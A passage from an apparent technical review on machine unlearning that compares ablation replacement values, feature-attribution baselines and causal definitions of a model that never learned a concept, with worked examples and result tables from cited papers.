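Li and Janson explain the differences by separating two effects of a replacement value. *Deletion* removes the information that the component provided about the input. *Spoofing* inserts other information. The new value might make the network treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

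Removing a component's information can affect a network differently from replacing it with false information. For example, a network might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappears and the rest of the network handles this sensibly, each label gets a probability of one half, and the loss is $\log 2$. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. In both cases, the component no longer reveals the true input, but in the second it also points to a false one.

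Mean ablation can spoof as well. Suppose a component outputs 1 for authors who write in English, 2 for French and 3 for Spanish, and a dataset contains equally many English and Spanish authors. The mean is 2, which later layers treat as "French", so replacing the component's output with the mean would make the network classify every author as writing in French.

### The value that does least damage

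Li and Janson's solution is to choose the constant that least changes the network's outputs. Write $M(x)$ for the original output on input $x$, and $M(x,a)$ for the output after setting the component to $a$. The loss gap for a constant $a$ is

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x,a)\big)\big]$$

and optimal ablation uses the value $a^*$ that makes $g(a)$ smallest.

No other total ablation can have a smaller gap. Such a method draws its value $a$ from some distribution that doesn't depend on the input, so its overall gap is an average of $g(a)$ over that distribution:

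$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)]\;\ge\;\min_a g(a)=g(a^*)$$

An average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes. The proof requires the value to be independent of the input, because otherwise a method could use a different good value for each prompt.

Li and Janson use this result to measure spoofing. The optimal constant contains no information about the input, so if another total ablation does more damage, deletion can't explain the difference, and they attribute all of it to spoofing. The optimal constant may still spoof a little, because a component that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value.

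The researchers started from the mean and used gradient descent to search for a better constant. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced each of 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn.

| Comparison method | Optimal gap as a share of its gap, median component (%) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual gap |
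|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9 | 1 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from spoofing. Treating all of that damage as the value of the missing information would greatly overestimate it. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907. This supports Li and Janson's interpretation, since people design counterfactual pairs partly to avoid conflicts with the rest of the network.

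The mean is the best constant when the rest of the network is linear in the component and the researcher measures squared error. LEACE arrives at the mean for a similar reason, since it minimises the squared change to the activations. Neither argument covers a network whose later layers respond to the change in a strongly non-linear way.

### When zero is a good choice

Older results on image networks favour zero over the mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off more and more units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that fixing the units at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their average values. They point out that fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes would probably hurt performance drastically. Their networks used an activation function that outputs zero for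 negative inputs, so later layers probably received zeros often, while the mean might have rarely occurred.

This is compatible with Li and Janson's proof, which shows that the optimal constant does at least as well as both zero and the mean but does not establish which of those two is better. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggest that each neuron has a "default-mode" value, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it. They estimate this value as the neuron's most common one and call the method peak ablation. Most of the neurons they examined had values centred on zero, but some had two peaks, neither at zero.

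Researchers replaced the values of randomly chosen attention neurons in three language models and an image model. Replacing half of them in Mistral 7B reduced its next-token accuracy from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with each neuron's most common value, 49.7 with its mean and 48.0 with zero. Resampling reduced it to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent, depending on the source of the replacement text. In the image model, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, the most common value did the least damage when half the neurons were replaced, but more than either zero or the mean at 90 percent. So a neuron's most common value isn't reliably the least harmful replacement, especially when many neurons are changed together.

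Zero and the mean often give similar results because they are nearly equal. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares how much accuracy several language models lost on grammar tests under each method. In five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were close to zero and the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Li and Janson ran their component test on a GPT-2 model, so the large difference they found between zero and the mean may not carry over to newer models. But similar results don't show that either value is optimal, because two nearly identical values would cause nearly identical spoofing.

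Recent work also finds that some conclusions hold when the removal method changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two ways of removing the five attention heads most important for school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduced performance on those problems by 40.6 percent, and replacing them with their mean values reduced it by 36.3 percent. Either method reduced general performance by about 1 percent.

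In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that a network relies on for a task, in five language models and six tasks. They used zero ablation for their main results but called zero "an arbitrary value", with no reason to expect it to be neutral. When they repeated the tests with means instead of zeros, the accuracy losses for attention heads and feed-forward blocks correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation. They also still found that switching off one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task it was found for, which was their main result.

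Other conclusions depend more on how researchers replace a component's activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding important components. Some gradient-based methods do well when researchers swap in activations from another input, but much worse when researchers set them to zero. A developer using these methods to locate knowledge for removal could therefore choose different components depending on which replacement they used.

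### Removing a few components or keeping only a few

The replacement value matters more when a researcher replaces most of a network. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, observes that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, "has no null value for a component's output". Oskin trained a model with GPT-2-small's architecture and identified the components that contributed most to each prediction. Oskin then replaced only those components in one test and everything except them in another.

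| Replacement value | Prediction changed after replacing the key components (%) | Prediction survived with only the key components (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81 | 33 |
| Mean | 74 | 5 |
| Resampled | 75 | 3 |

On the same model and components, the choice of replacement value changed the result by at most 7 percentage points in the removal test but by 30 in the keep-only test. A researcher using zeros in the keep-only test would conclude that these components were enough for a third of the predictions, while one using resampled values would conclude that they were hardly ever enough.

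Oskin explains why zeros give the more flattering result. Many components push against the token the model finally predicts, and in this model their total push was typically twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Writing zero everywhere else also removes this opposition, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One set of attention heads preserved 69.9 percent of the model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero, but setting that set to zero instead lowered accuracy by only 5.6 percent. The paper explains that success in a keep-only test can come from redundancy, or from removing heads that interfere with the task.

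The remaining components can also compensate for a removal. When Oskin removed a prediction's top contributors, the predicted token's score fell by only 42 to 50 percent of what they had contributed, because the other components recomputed their outputs and made up about half the loss. So even a replacement value with no spoofing wouldn't show how much knowledge the removed component held, since other components can do part of what it did.

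Overwriting a neuron with a constant is limited as a test of absence because neurons are redundant. Li and Janson note that the value of almost any neuron can be nearly recovered from the other neurons in its layer. The overwritten neuron becomes uninformative, but the layer may contain almost as much information as before.

### Does the best performance suit forgetting?

Li and Janson want to know how well a network could do without a component. A developer who wants a model to forget usually expects it to do worse, so choosing the replacement value that preserves the most performance may seem counterproductive.

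Li had worked towards the opposite goal in an earlier paper, *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023), which defines removing a behaviour as giving the model a high loss on examples of it while keeping the loss low on unrelated behaviours. The researchers tried to stop GPT-2-small from writing toxic text by cutting connections between its components. Out of 11,611 connections, they replaced 12 with zeros or, in a separate run, 84 with means. On toxic prompts, the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.328 with zeros and 0.280 with means, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model's loss on toxic text hardly changed, going from 4.954 to 5.027 with zeros and 4.895 with means. The edited models still predicted toxic text about as well as before, so by the paper's definition they had barely lost the behaviour.

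High loss is also a poor guide to what a model has forgotten, because spoofing raises it too. If a developer deletes a component by setting its output to zero, an attacker with access to the weights could add the optimal constant instead. In Li and Janson's test, this would undo about nine tenths of the damage for the median component, even though the constant contains nothing about any particular prompt. The model would have forgotten much less than its loss suggested. Optimal ablation is therefore a useful check on forgetting, since it measures how well the model performs without the component's information and with most of the spoofing removed.

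Whether the optimal constant is also a good reference depends on the examples the developer uses to find it. Suppose one component alone determines which language the model names for an author. If the developer optimises only over questions about a French author, the best constant is the one that makes the model answer "French". This constant doesn't depend on the prompt, so using it counts as total ablation, and it causes no loss. But the model still gives the answer it was supposed to forget. A mean over the same questions would have the same fault, because a value can contain what all the prompts have in common without containing any information about which prompt the model received.

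The result is much better if the developer optimises the constant over the retain set. With KL divergence as the loss, the best output that ignores the prompt is the average of the original model's outputs. If half the retained authors write in English and a fifth in French, the model would give those languages probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.20, as the retrained model did in the made-up example at the start. This works only if some value of the component produces that mixture, and real components rarely control one fact so neatly. Still, the optimal constant can represent reasonable uncertainty about an unfamiliar author, as long as the forget set plays no part in choosing it.

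A developer could also train the network to have a neutral value. Dropout sets randomly chosen components to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a component isn't working. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures deletion accurately, but they warn that dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components. Morcos and colleagues describe how a network that memorises its data could withstand dropout by copying information from one unit into several others. Dropout can therefore make zero a better stand-in for a missing component but also make the knowledge harder to remove.

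## Whether a neutral baseline exists in attribution methods

A researcher who ablates part of a network has to choose a value to stand for the missing part. Researchers who explain a model's predictions face a similar choice with its inputs. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the features of an input, such as the pixels of a picture or the entries on a loan application. To measure a feature's contribution, a researcher compares the prediction with what the model would have predicted without that feature.

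Most models can't run with a feature missing. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so the researcher fills the gap with a baseline value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that nobody can remove a feature from a typical network without retraining it, so a baseline only simulates absence. The baseline is also a value the feature could really have. If black stands for "missing", a missing pixel looks the same as a pixel that is actually black.

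### How the baseline sets the question

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare attribution to blame. When people blame a cause for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the model's responses along the way. The attribution for feature $i$ is

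$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the model's score for one class and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Take a model with a single feature and the output $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that the feature doesn't matter. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2\times0.5=1$. With a baseline of 1, the output never changes along the path and the attribution is 0.

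The main alternative borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) describe a version that uses a baseline. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's attribution is its average change over all possible orders:

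$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

With either method, the attributions add up to the same total:

$$\sum_i \phi_i=\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=f(x)-f(b)$$

Shapley values sum to $f(x) - f(b)$ because every order of switching features from the baseline to the input starts at $f(b)$ and ends at $f(x)$. Integrated Gradients attributions have the same total, but the two methods can divide it differently. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

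The baseline determines what the attributions explain. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30 percent risk of default. If the baseline is an average applicant with a 20 percent risk, the attributions divide the 10-percentage-point difference among the applicant's features and explain why this person is riskier than average. If the baseline is someone who recently got a loan, with a 5 percent risk, they divide 25 points and explain why the applicant is riskier than that borrower. Both comparisons are sensible, but neither baseline is an applicant about whom the bank knows nothing.

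### Black, average and blurred inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for almost the whole prediction. They also want it to carry no signal, and recommend a black image for object recognition. A low score alone isn't enough because tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions measured against it could reflect peculiarities of the altered photograph.

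With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution because $x_i-b_i$ is zero for them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels get zero attribution even if the model relied on them to recognise it. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained models, so comparing a photograph with it may not be very relevant.

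In other kinds of data, zero may mean whatever the person who coded the data decided. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions about him.

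Using the average value as the baseline avoids this problem in a linear model, because the result no longer depends on how gender is coded. But the average gender is part male and part female, which matches nobody in the data. In pictures, areas that resemble the average get too little credit, as black areas do with a black baseline. Blurring replaces each pixel with a mixture of its neighbours, which assumes that the important information is in the fine detail. It leaves large shapes and colours in place, so a blurred elephant may still be recognisable as a large grey animal.

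### Draws from the data

A researcher can average the model's output over many replacement values from real data instead of using one fixed value. Drawing these values from their marginal distribution ignores the features that are still present. For example, if the model uses weight and body mass index (BMI), the researcher might keep one person's weight of 100 kilograms and insert the BMI of someone very thin. This method assumes that the model gives sensible outputs for combinations that may never occur.

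Conditional draws use only values that fit the features still present, such as the BMIs of people who weigh about 100 kilograms. The combinations are realistic, but weight still provides part of the information about BMI that the researcher was trying to remove. The method can also assign importance to features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicted mortality without BMI. BMI still appeared important under conditional Shapley values because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

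Sundararajan and Najmi show how this happens with a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other feature, $x$. Almost all the data consist of two equally common cases, (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output is about 2.5. For the rare input (5, 5), the output is 25. Either feature is enough to identify this input, so $x$ and $y$ each get half the difference between 25 and 2.5, or 11.25. Conditional draws are also hard to estimate when features are continuous, because few examples share exact values. Using data from diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used only three of ten features. The conditional method also gave credit to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise made it credit all ten equally.

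Chen and colleagues recommend marginal draws for finding which features a model's formula uses, and conditional draws for finding which information its predictions depend on. They also warn that a neutral, uninformative baseline "may not exist".

### A neutral decision

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, propose defining a neutral baseline by the model's output instead of its input. If a bank refuses every applicant whose predicted risk is above 50 percent, an output of exactly 50 percent gives the bank no reason to decide either way. The baseline is an input that produces this output. Attributions relative to this baseline explain why an applicant's predicted risk is above or below the threshold, which is probably what the applicant wants to know.

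Many inputs can produce the same neutral output. An applicant with a low income and no debts might get it, and so might one with a high income and heavy debts. Izzo and colleagues choose among these inputs by treating the features alike. For a simple model in which income lowers the risk and debt raises it, they would start with the lowest debt and the highest income in the data, then raise the debt and lower the income by the same number of percentiles until the output reaches 50 percent. They prove that this works for a network with one layer, if its features are continuous and its output only rises or only falls as each feature grows. With more layers, the method combines several baselines, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

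They tested the idea on artificial data and on records of credit card defaults. As they replaced more features, their neutral baseline was the only one that steadily brought the model's confidence down to zero on both datasets, which is largely what they designed it to do. In a stronger test, they replaced the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, but draws from the data did best on the artificial data.

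A neutral decision is not the same as missing information. A bank may know everything about an applicant whose high income and heavy debts happen to cancel out. If only 5 percent of borrowers default, a well-calibrated model that knew nothing about an applicant would predict a 5 percent chance of default rather than the neutral 50 percent.

### A healthy version of the same scan

Some diseases show up as the absence of a signal. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the example of manometry, which measures pressure in the oesophagus. A disorder can appear as missing pressure waves, which the image shows as low values. A baseline of zero then gives the diseased region almost no credit, because its values are already close to the baseline.

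The researchers therefore require "semantic missingness", which means that the baseline must give the classifier no evidence of the disease, look like a real scan and stay close to the patient's own scan. They use generative models to produce a healthy version of each scan in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and turns it back into an image. The second adds noise to the scan, then removes it with a diffusion model guided toward a healthy result.

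The table gives the percentage of attribution that fell outside the diseased area marked in each dataset, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Blurred scan | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random training scans | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Average healthy scan | 81 | 91 | 83 |
| Healthy version (VAE) | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |

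The healthy versions are better overall, although the blurred scan comes close on chest X-rays and most of the attribution still falls outside the marked area. An average of other people's healthy scans doesn't do as well, probably because it also differs from the patient's scan in ways unrelated to the disease.

These scores measure agreement with the marked area, but the classifier may have relied on something else. Geiger and colleagues found a sign of this on all three datasets. They took an attribution map, deleted everything outside the marked area, and replaced pixels in the order the map ranked them. If the classifier relied mainly on that area, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't. They couldn't tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the scan or reacting to the unnatural pixels.

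A healthy version of a scan resembles an anchor concept in an image generator, since both are close to the original but lack its defining feature. Using the healthy version as a baseline requires someone to have already decided what "healthy" looks like, and the resulting attribution explains only why the scan looks diseased rather than healthy.

### A test for leftover and added patterns

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) test baselines by their effect on the model, whether or not they look natural. They describe a model's output as a sum of contributions from patterns, which are groups of features that have an effect only when all are present. A bird classifier might have a pattern of forehead, eyes and beak. A good baseline for the forehead should switch off every pattern that includes the forehead and create no new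 ones. Blurring the forehead may leave part of the pattern's effect, while blacking out all three features may create a black line that the model responds to.

The contribution of a pattern $S$ is the part of the output that smaller groups of the same features can't explain:

$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For two features $p$ and $q$, this is $v(\{p,q\})-v(\{p\})-v(\{q\})+v(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that both features are at their baselines.

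Suppose the model is $f=w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ and the input is (3, 4), so the output is $w$. Setting $x_p$ to 2 or $x_q$ to 3 makes the output zero whatever the other feature's value, so 2 and 3 are the correct baselines by this standard. The table compares them with a baseline of 1 for each feature.

| Features at their actual values | Output with baselines 2 and 3 | Output with baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
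| Neither | 0 | $2w$ |
| Only $x_p$ | 0 | $-2w$ |
| Only $x_q$ | 0 | $-w$ |
| Both | $w$ | $w$ |

With the correct baselines, the model has one pattern, which contains both features and contributes $w$. The Shapley value splits it equally, so each feature gets $0.5w$. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same model appears to have four patterns: a constant of $2w$, $-4w$ from $x_p$ alone, $-3w$ from $x_q$ alone and $6w$ from the pair. Each feature gets its own contribution plus half of the pair's, which gives $-4w+3w=-w$ for $x_p$ and $-3w+3w=0$ for $x_q$.

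Both sets of attributions add up correctly, the first to $w-0=w$ and the second to $w-2w=-w$, so checking the total can't reveal a bad baseline.

To test baselines on real networks, Ren and colleagues used 20 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided each picture into an 8-by-8 grid, replaced randomly chosen squares, and computed

$$R=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_S|I'_S|-\sum_S|I^{\text{noise}}_S|}{\sum_S|I_S|}\right]$$

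where $I_S$ comes from the original picture, $I'_S$ from the masked one and $I^{\text{noise}}_S$ from white noise, which sets off some patterns in any network. Patterns that survive the masking raise $R$, and so do new ones, so a lower value is better.

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional draws | 0.38 | 0.40 |
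| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, filling squares with zeros left the pictures with more total pattern strength than the originals, even after the noise term was subtracted, perhaps because removing part of one digit can make it look like another. The mean was the best of the standard baselines on MNIST but the worst on CIFAR-10, so a baseline that works on one dataset may not work on another.

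The researchers learned the baseline with their own method. They show that $m$ wrong baseline values can split one large pattern into as many as $2^m$ smaller ones, as in the example, where two wrong values produced four, so their method searches for values that keep the effects of small patterns weak. Since $R$ also rewards weak patterns, the learned baseline had an advantage in this comparison. The method also found at least 98 percent of the correct baseline values in a test on 100 artificial functions where those values were known.

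"Correct" here means giving the simplest account of the model, and that criterion is also a choice. Baselines of 1 and 1 still give a valid answer to a different question, which is why the output is $w$ at (3, 4) instead of $2w$ at (1, 1). The search also has to use the same baseline for many inputs. If it could pick a separate baseline for each input, the input itself would be a perfect choice, because replacing a feature with its own value changes nothing and leaves no patterns to count.

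Some models have no neutral value by this test. In $f=(x-2)(y-3)+(x-5)(z-1)$, setting $x$ to 2 makes the first product zero but leaves the second, and setting it to 5 does the reverse. No baseline for $x$ removes its influence on both products. Real networks use the same feature in many patterns, so this problem is probably common.

### Reporting the choice of baseline

If no baseline is always neutral, it matters how much the choice affects the results. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared baselines on five datasets of records such as credit card transactions and spam emails. For each baseline and each of four attribution methods, they ranked the features by importance, replaced the highest-ranked ones with random noise and measured how much the model's performance fell. A large fall suggests that the model really used those features.

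No baseline was best everywhere. Fixed values, blurring, values close to the original input and averages from the training data often did well. Uniform random values and the training example furthest from the input often did little better than a random comparison, if at all. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well. The experiment shows that the choice of baseline can affect how useful a ranking is, but the experiment doesn't measure how many places a feature moves in the ranking.

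Images provide more direct evidence of disagreement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) showed that the sign of most features' contributions can change when Integrated Gradients uses a mean baseline instead of a zero baseline. A feature may therefore count for a prediction under one baseline and against it under the other.

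Sarpong and Commey don't regard this as a fault in itself, because different baselines answer different questions. They object when researchers don't state their baseline or present the result as the only correct attribution. Their ten-item checklist for papers includes the exact baseline or the distribution it came from, the meaning of a feature's absence, and the known ways the method can fail. If two methods disagree, they advise first checking whether both explain the same output and use the same baseline and definition of absence.

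They also write that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for pictures, which seems to conflict with the view that every stated baseline answers some question. Both can be true if hardly anyone wants the answer that a black image gives. A researcher therefore has to defend the choice of baseline as well as report it.

### Which lessons carry over to unlearning

Ren and colleagues' test suggests that a reference for unlearning should leave no information about the target concept and add none of its own, much like deletion without spoofing inside a network. Many evaluations of unlearning check mainly for leftover information, so they can miss false beliefs such as those that training on altered biographies can create. Reporting the two errors separately would be better than combining them as $R$ does, because a developer has to fix leftover knowledge with more forgetting and false beliefs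 with a different reference.

The ambiguity that Ancona and colleagues describe also applies to unlearning. It arises whenever the reference is also an ordinary output, such as "I don't know", so testers need evidence beyond the output itself.

Comparing results under several references would also help. In the earlier made-up example of the French author, with five possible answers, one model gives each answer a probability of 0.2, and refusal training has raised another model's probability of "I don't know" to 0.95. The table gives each model's total variation distance from three references, where 0 is a perfect match.

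| Reference | Model with equal probabilities | Model trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Uniform output | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Reporting only the last row would suggest that refusal training worked much better, but the other two rows support the opposite conclusion. The models are the same in every row, so the disagreement comes entirely from the reference. Testing a finished model against more references takes little compute if the references are fixed outputs, but a retrained reference model has to be trained first.

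Other lessons from attribution don't transfer to unlearning, because attribution changes the input to a fixed model, whereas unlearning changes the model. A researcher who gets a misleading explanation from a bad baseline can try another baseline in minutes, but a bad training target can damage the model's other abilities, and trying another means repeating the unlearning.

It is also less important for a training target to look natural than for an attribution baseline. A fixed classifier may respond strangely to a black image because its training data contained few or none. An unlearning method trains the model to produce its reference, so an output that was once unusual can become routine. Naturalness still matters when a method builds its target by overwriting activations in a frozen copy of the model, as Gu and colleagues do with zeros, because the zeros can make the copy's later layers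 respond strangely. Optimal ablation tries to reduce this problem.

Attribution and unlearning differ most in their use of retraining, which is usually a poor way to explain a model but a natural standard for unlearning. Chen and colleagues consider training a separate model for each set of available features. If every model were optimal, this would give exactly the average prediction that conditional draws try to estimate. In practice, the new models are imperfect and unrelated to the original, so the researchers find their predictions unsatisfying as an explanation of it. But someone who wants their data removed is asking for a different model, so the lack of a neutral input doesn't show that unlearning lacks a suitable reference.

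For the same reason, a developer can't always choose any reference they like, even if they disclose it. A researcher explaining a loan decision can choose which comparison to make, but when a patient withdraws consent, that request determines which comparison the developer must make.

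## Whether a model without the concept is well defined

When a patient withdraws consent, the developer knows which record is involved and can work out which training run to compare with. But a request to forget Harry Potter specifies only a subject, and a model could have failed to learn about that subject in several ways. Causal inference, the study of what would happen if something were different, has conditions for deciding whether such a request specifies a single model. Epidemiologists have argued over a very similar problem with obesity.

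### When a "what if" question has one answer

Causal inference often starts from potential outcomes, where $Y_i(t)$ is the outcome that person $i$ would have under treatment $t$. The effect of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. As *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* points out, a person receives only one treatment at a time, so nobody can observe both terms. Unlearning has the same structure, with a training run in place of the person and the training data in place of the treatment. The original model is the outcome under $D$ and the retrained model is the outcome under $R$. Unlike a doctor, a developer with enough money can produce both outcomes.

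The subtraction makes sense only if each term has a single value. The usual condition is consistency, which *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* writes as

$$Y_i=Y_i(t)\quad\text{if}\quad T_i=t$$

where $T_i$ is the treatment the person actually received and $Y_i$ is the outcome they actually had. In other words, the outcome may depend on which treatment a person gets but not on how they come to get it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives "starting breastfeeding" as a treatment that probably breaks this condition. Some mothers who start continue for three months and others stop sooner, and some add other food, so the same label could lead to different infant weights. One person can then have several potential outcomes under one label, as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains. The versions don't have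 to be identical, though. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, it is enough that the differences between them don't meaningfully change the effect.

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. These studies compare people with different body mass indexes but don't specify how anyone's BMI would change. Someone could reach a BMI of 20 through diet, exercise or surgery such as liposuction. The effect on lifespan could depend on the method, since exercise, for example, may also strengthen the heart, and surgery has its own risks. In a passage quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Hernán and Taubman call the outcome under a BMI of 20 "too vague a concept".

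According to *Paper 1*, a reading group's summary of the article, an analyst who still wants a single number can assume that every way of changing BMI has the same effect, which is unlikely to be true. Alternatively, the analyst can imagine giving obese people the same mixture of diets, habits and other causes of weight as everyone else, which is hardly feasible.

Judea Pearl's 2018 reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defends the original question. Pearl defines the effect of obesity by imagining an intervention that sets a person's obesity to some level and changes nothing else, regardless of how a doctor would do this in practice. He writes the result as $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$. Under this definition, consistency is a theorem, so it can't fail. Similarly, nobody can change tyre pressure without changing the amount of air, its temperature or its volume, but the pressure still has a definite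 effect on how bumpy the road feels.

Pearl makes an exception for instructions that leave a choice open. "Paint the wall red or blue" leads to a range of results unless someone adds an assumption about how to choose. A request to forget also leaves a choice open, because a model that no longer connects Harry Potter with magic has to connect him with something else. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses gene knockouts as an example of intervention. Biologists can avoid the problem there because a gene can have zero activity, whereas there is no agreed zero for knowledge of a fictional character. VanderWeele (2018) attributes this kind of ambiguity to not specifying enough about the rest of the universe, which for a language model includes the rest of the training text.

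### Intervening and backtracking

Pearl's framework describes a system with equations. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a background condition, which stands for everything the equations leave out. Answering a "what if" question about a particular case takes three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. Intervene by replacing the equation for one variable with a fixed value.
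3. Predict the other variables from the changed equations and the same background conditions.

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through an example with three equations:

$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=X+Y+U_Z$$

Suppose the observed values are $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$. The background conditions must then be $U_X=1$, $U_Y=1$ and $U_Z=-1$. To find out what would have happened if $Y$ had been 3, we replace the equation for $Y$ with $Y=3$. $X$ stays at 1 because $Y$ doesn't influence it, and $Z$ becomes $1+3-1=3$.

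A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions instead. It treats $Y=3$ as something that came about in the normal way and works out what must have been different earlier. This no longer gives a unique answer:

| How $Y$ comes to be 3 | $X$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on $Y$ | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, with a change only in $U_Y$ | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, with a change only in $X$ | 2 | 4 |
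| Backtracking, with half the change in each | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues favor small changes in the background conditions, but someone still has to decide what counts as small. They consider interventional counterfactuals suited to questions about what a cause does, and backtracking counterfactuals suited to diagnosis, where the question is how a situation could have arisen.

Deleting the Harry Potter novels from the training data and retraining is an intervention. It leaves everything else in place, including thousands of reviews that exist only because Rowling wrote the novels. Backtracking instead means working out how the training data could have come to lack the novels, and several histories are possible. A web crawler might have missed the files, which would leave the reviews in the data, or Rowling might never have written the novels, and then there would be no reviews.

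### Four models that never knew Harry Potter

"A model that never knew Harry Potter" could therefore mean a model trained on any of at least four bodies of text. The answers in the table are predictions, not results.

| Training text | "Who is Harry Potter?" | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the novels | A boy wizard in novels by J. K. Rowling | Withdrawing the novels at their owner's request |
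| Nothing that mentions him or his world | A guess about a stranger, or "I don't know" | Making the model lose the subject |
| Text from a world where Rowling never wrote the novels | Much the same guess | Estimating the novels' influence on everything else |
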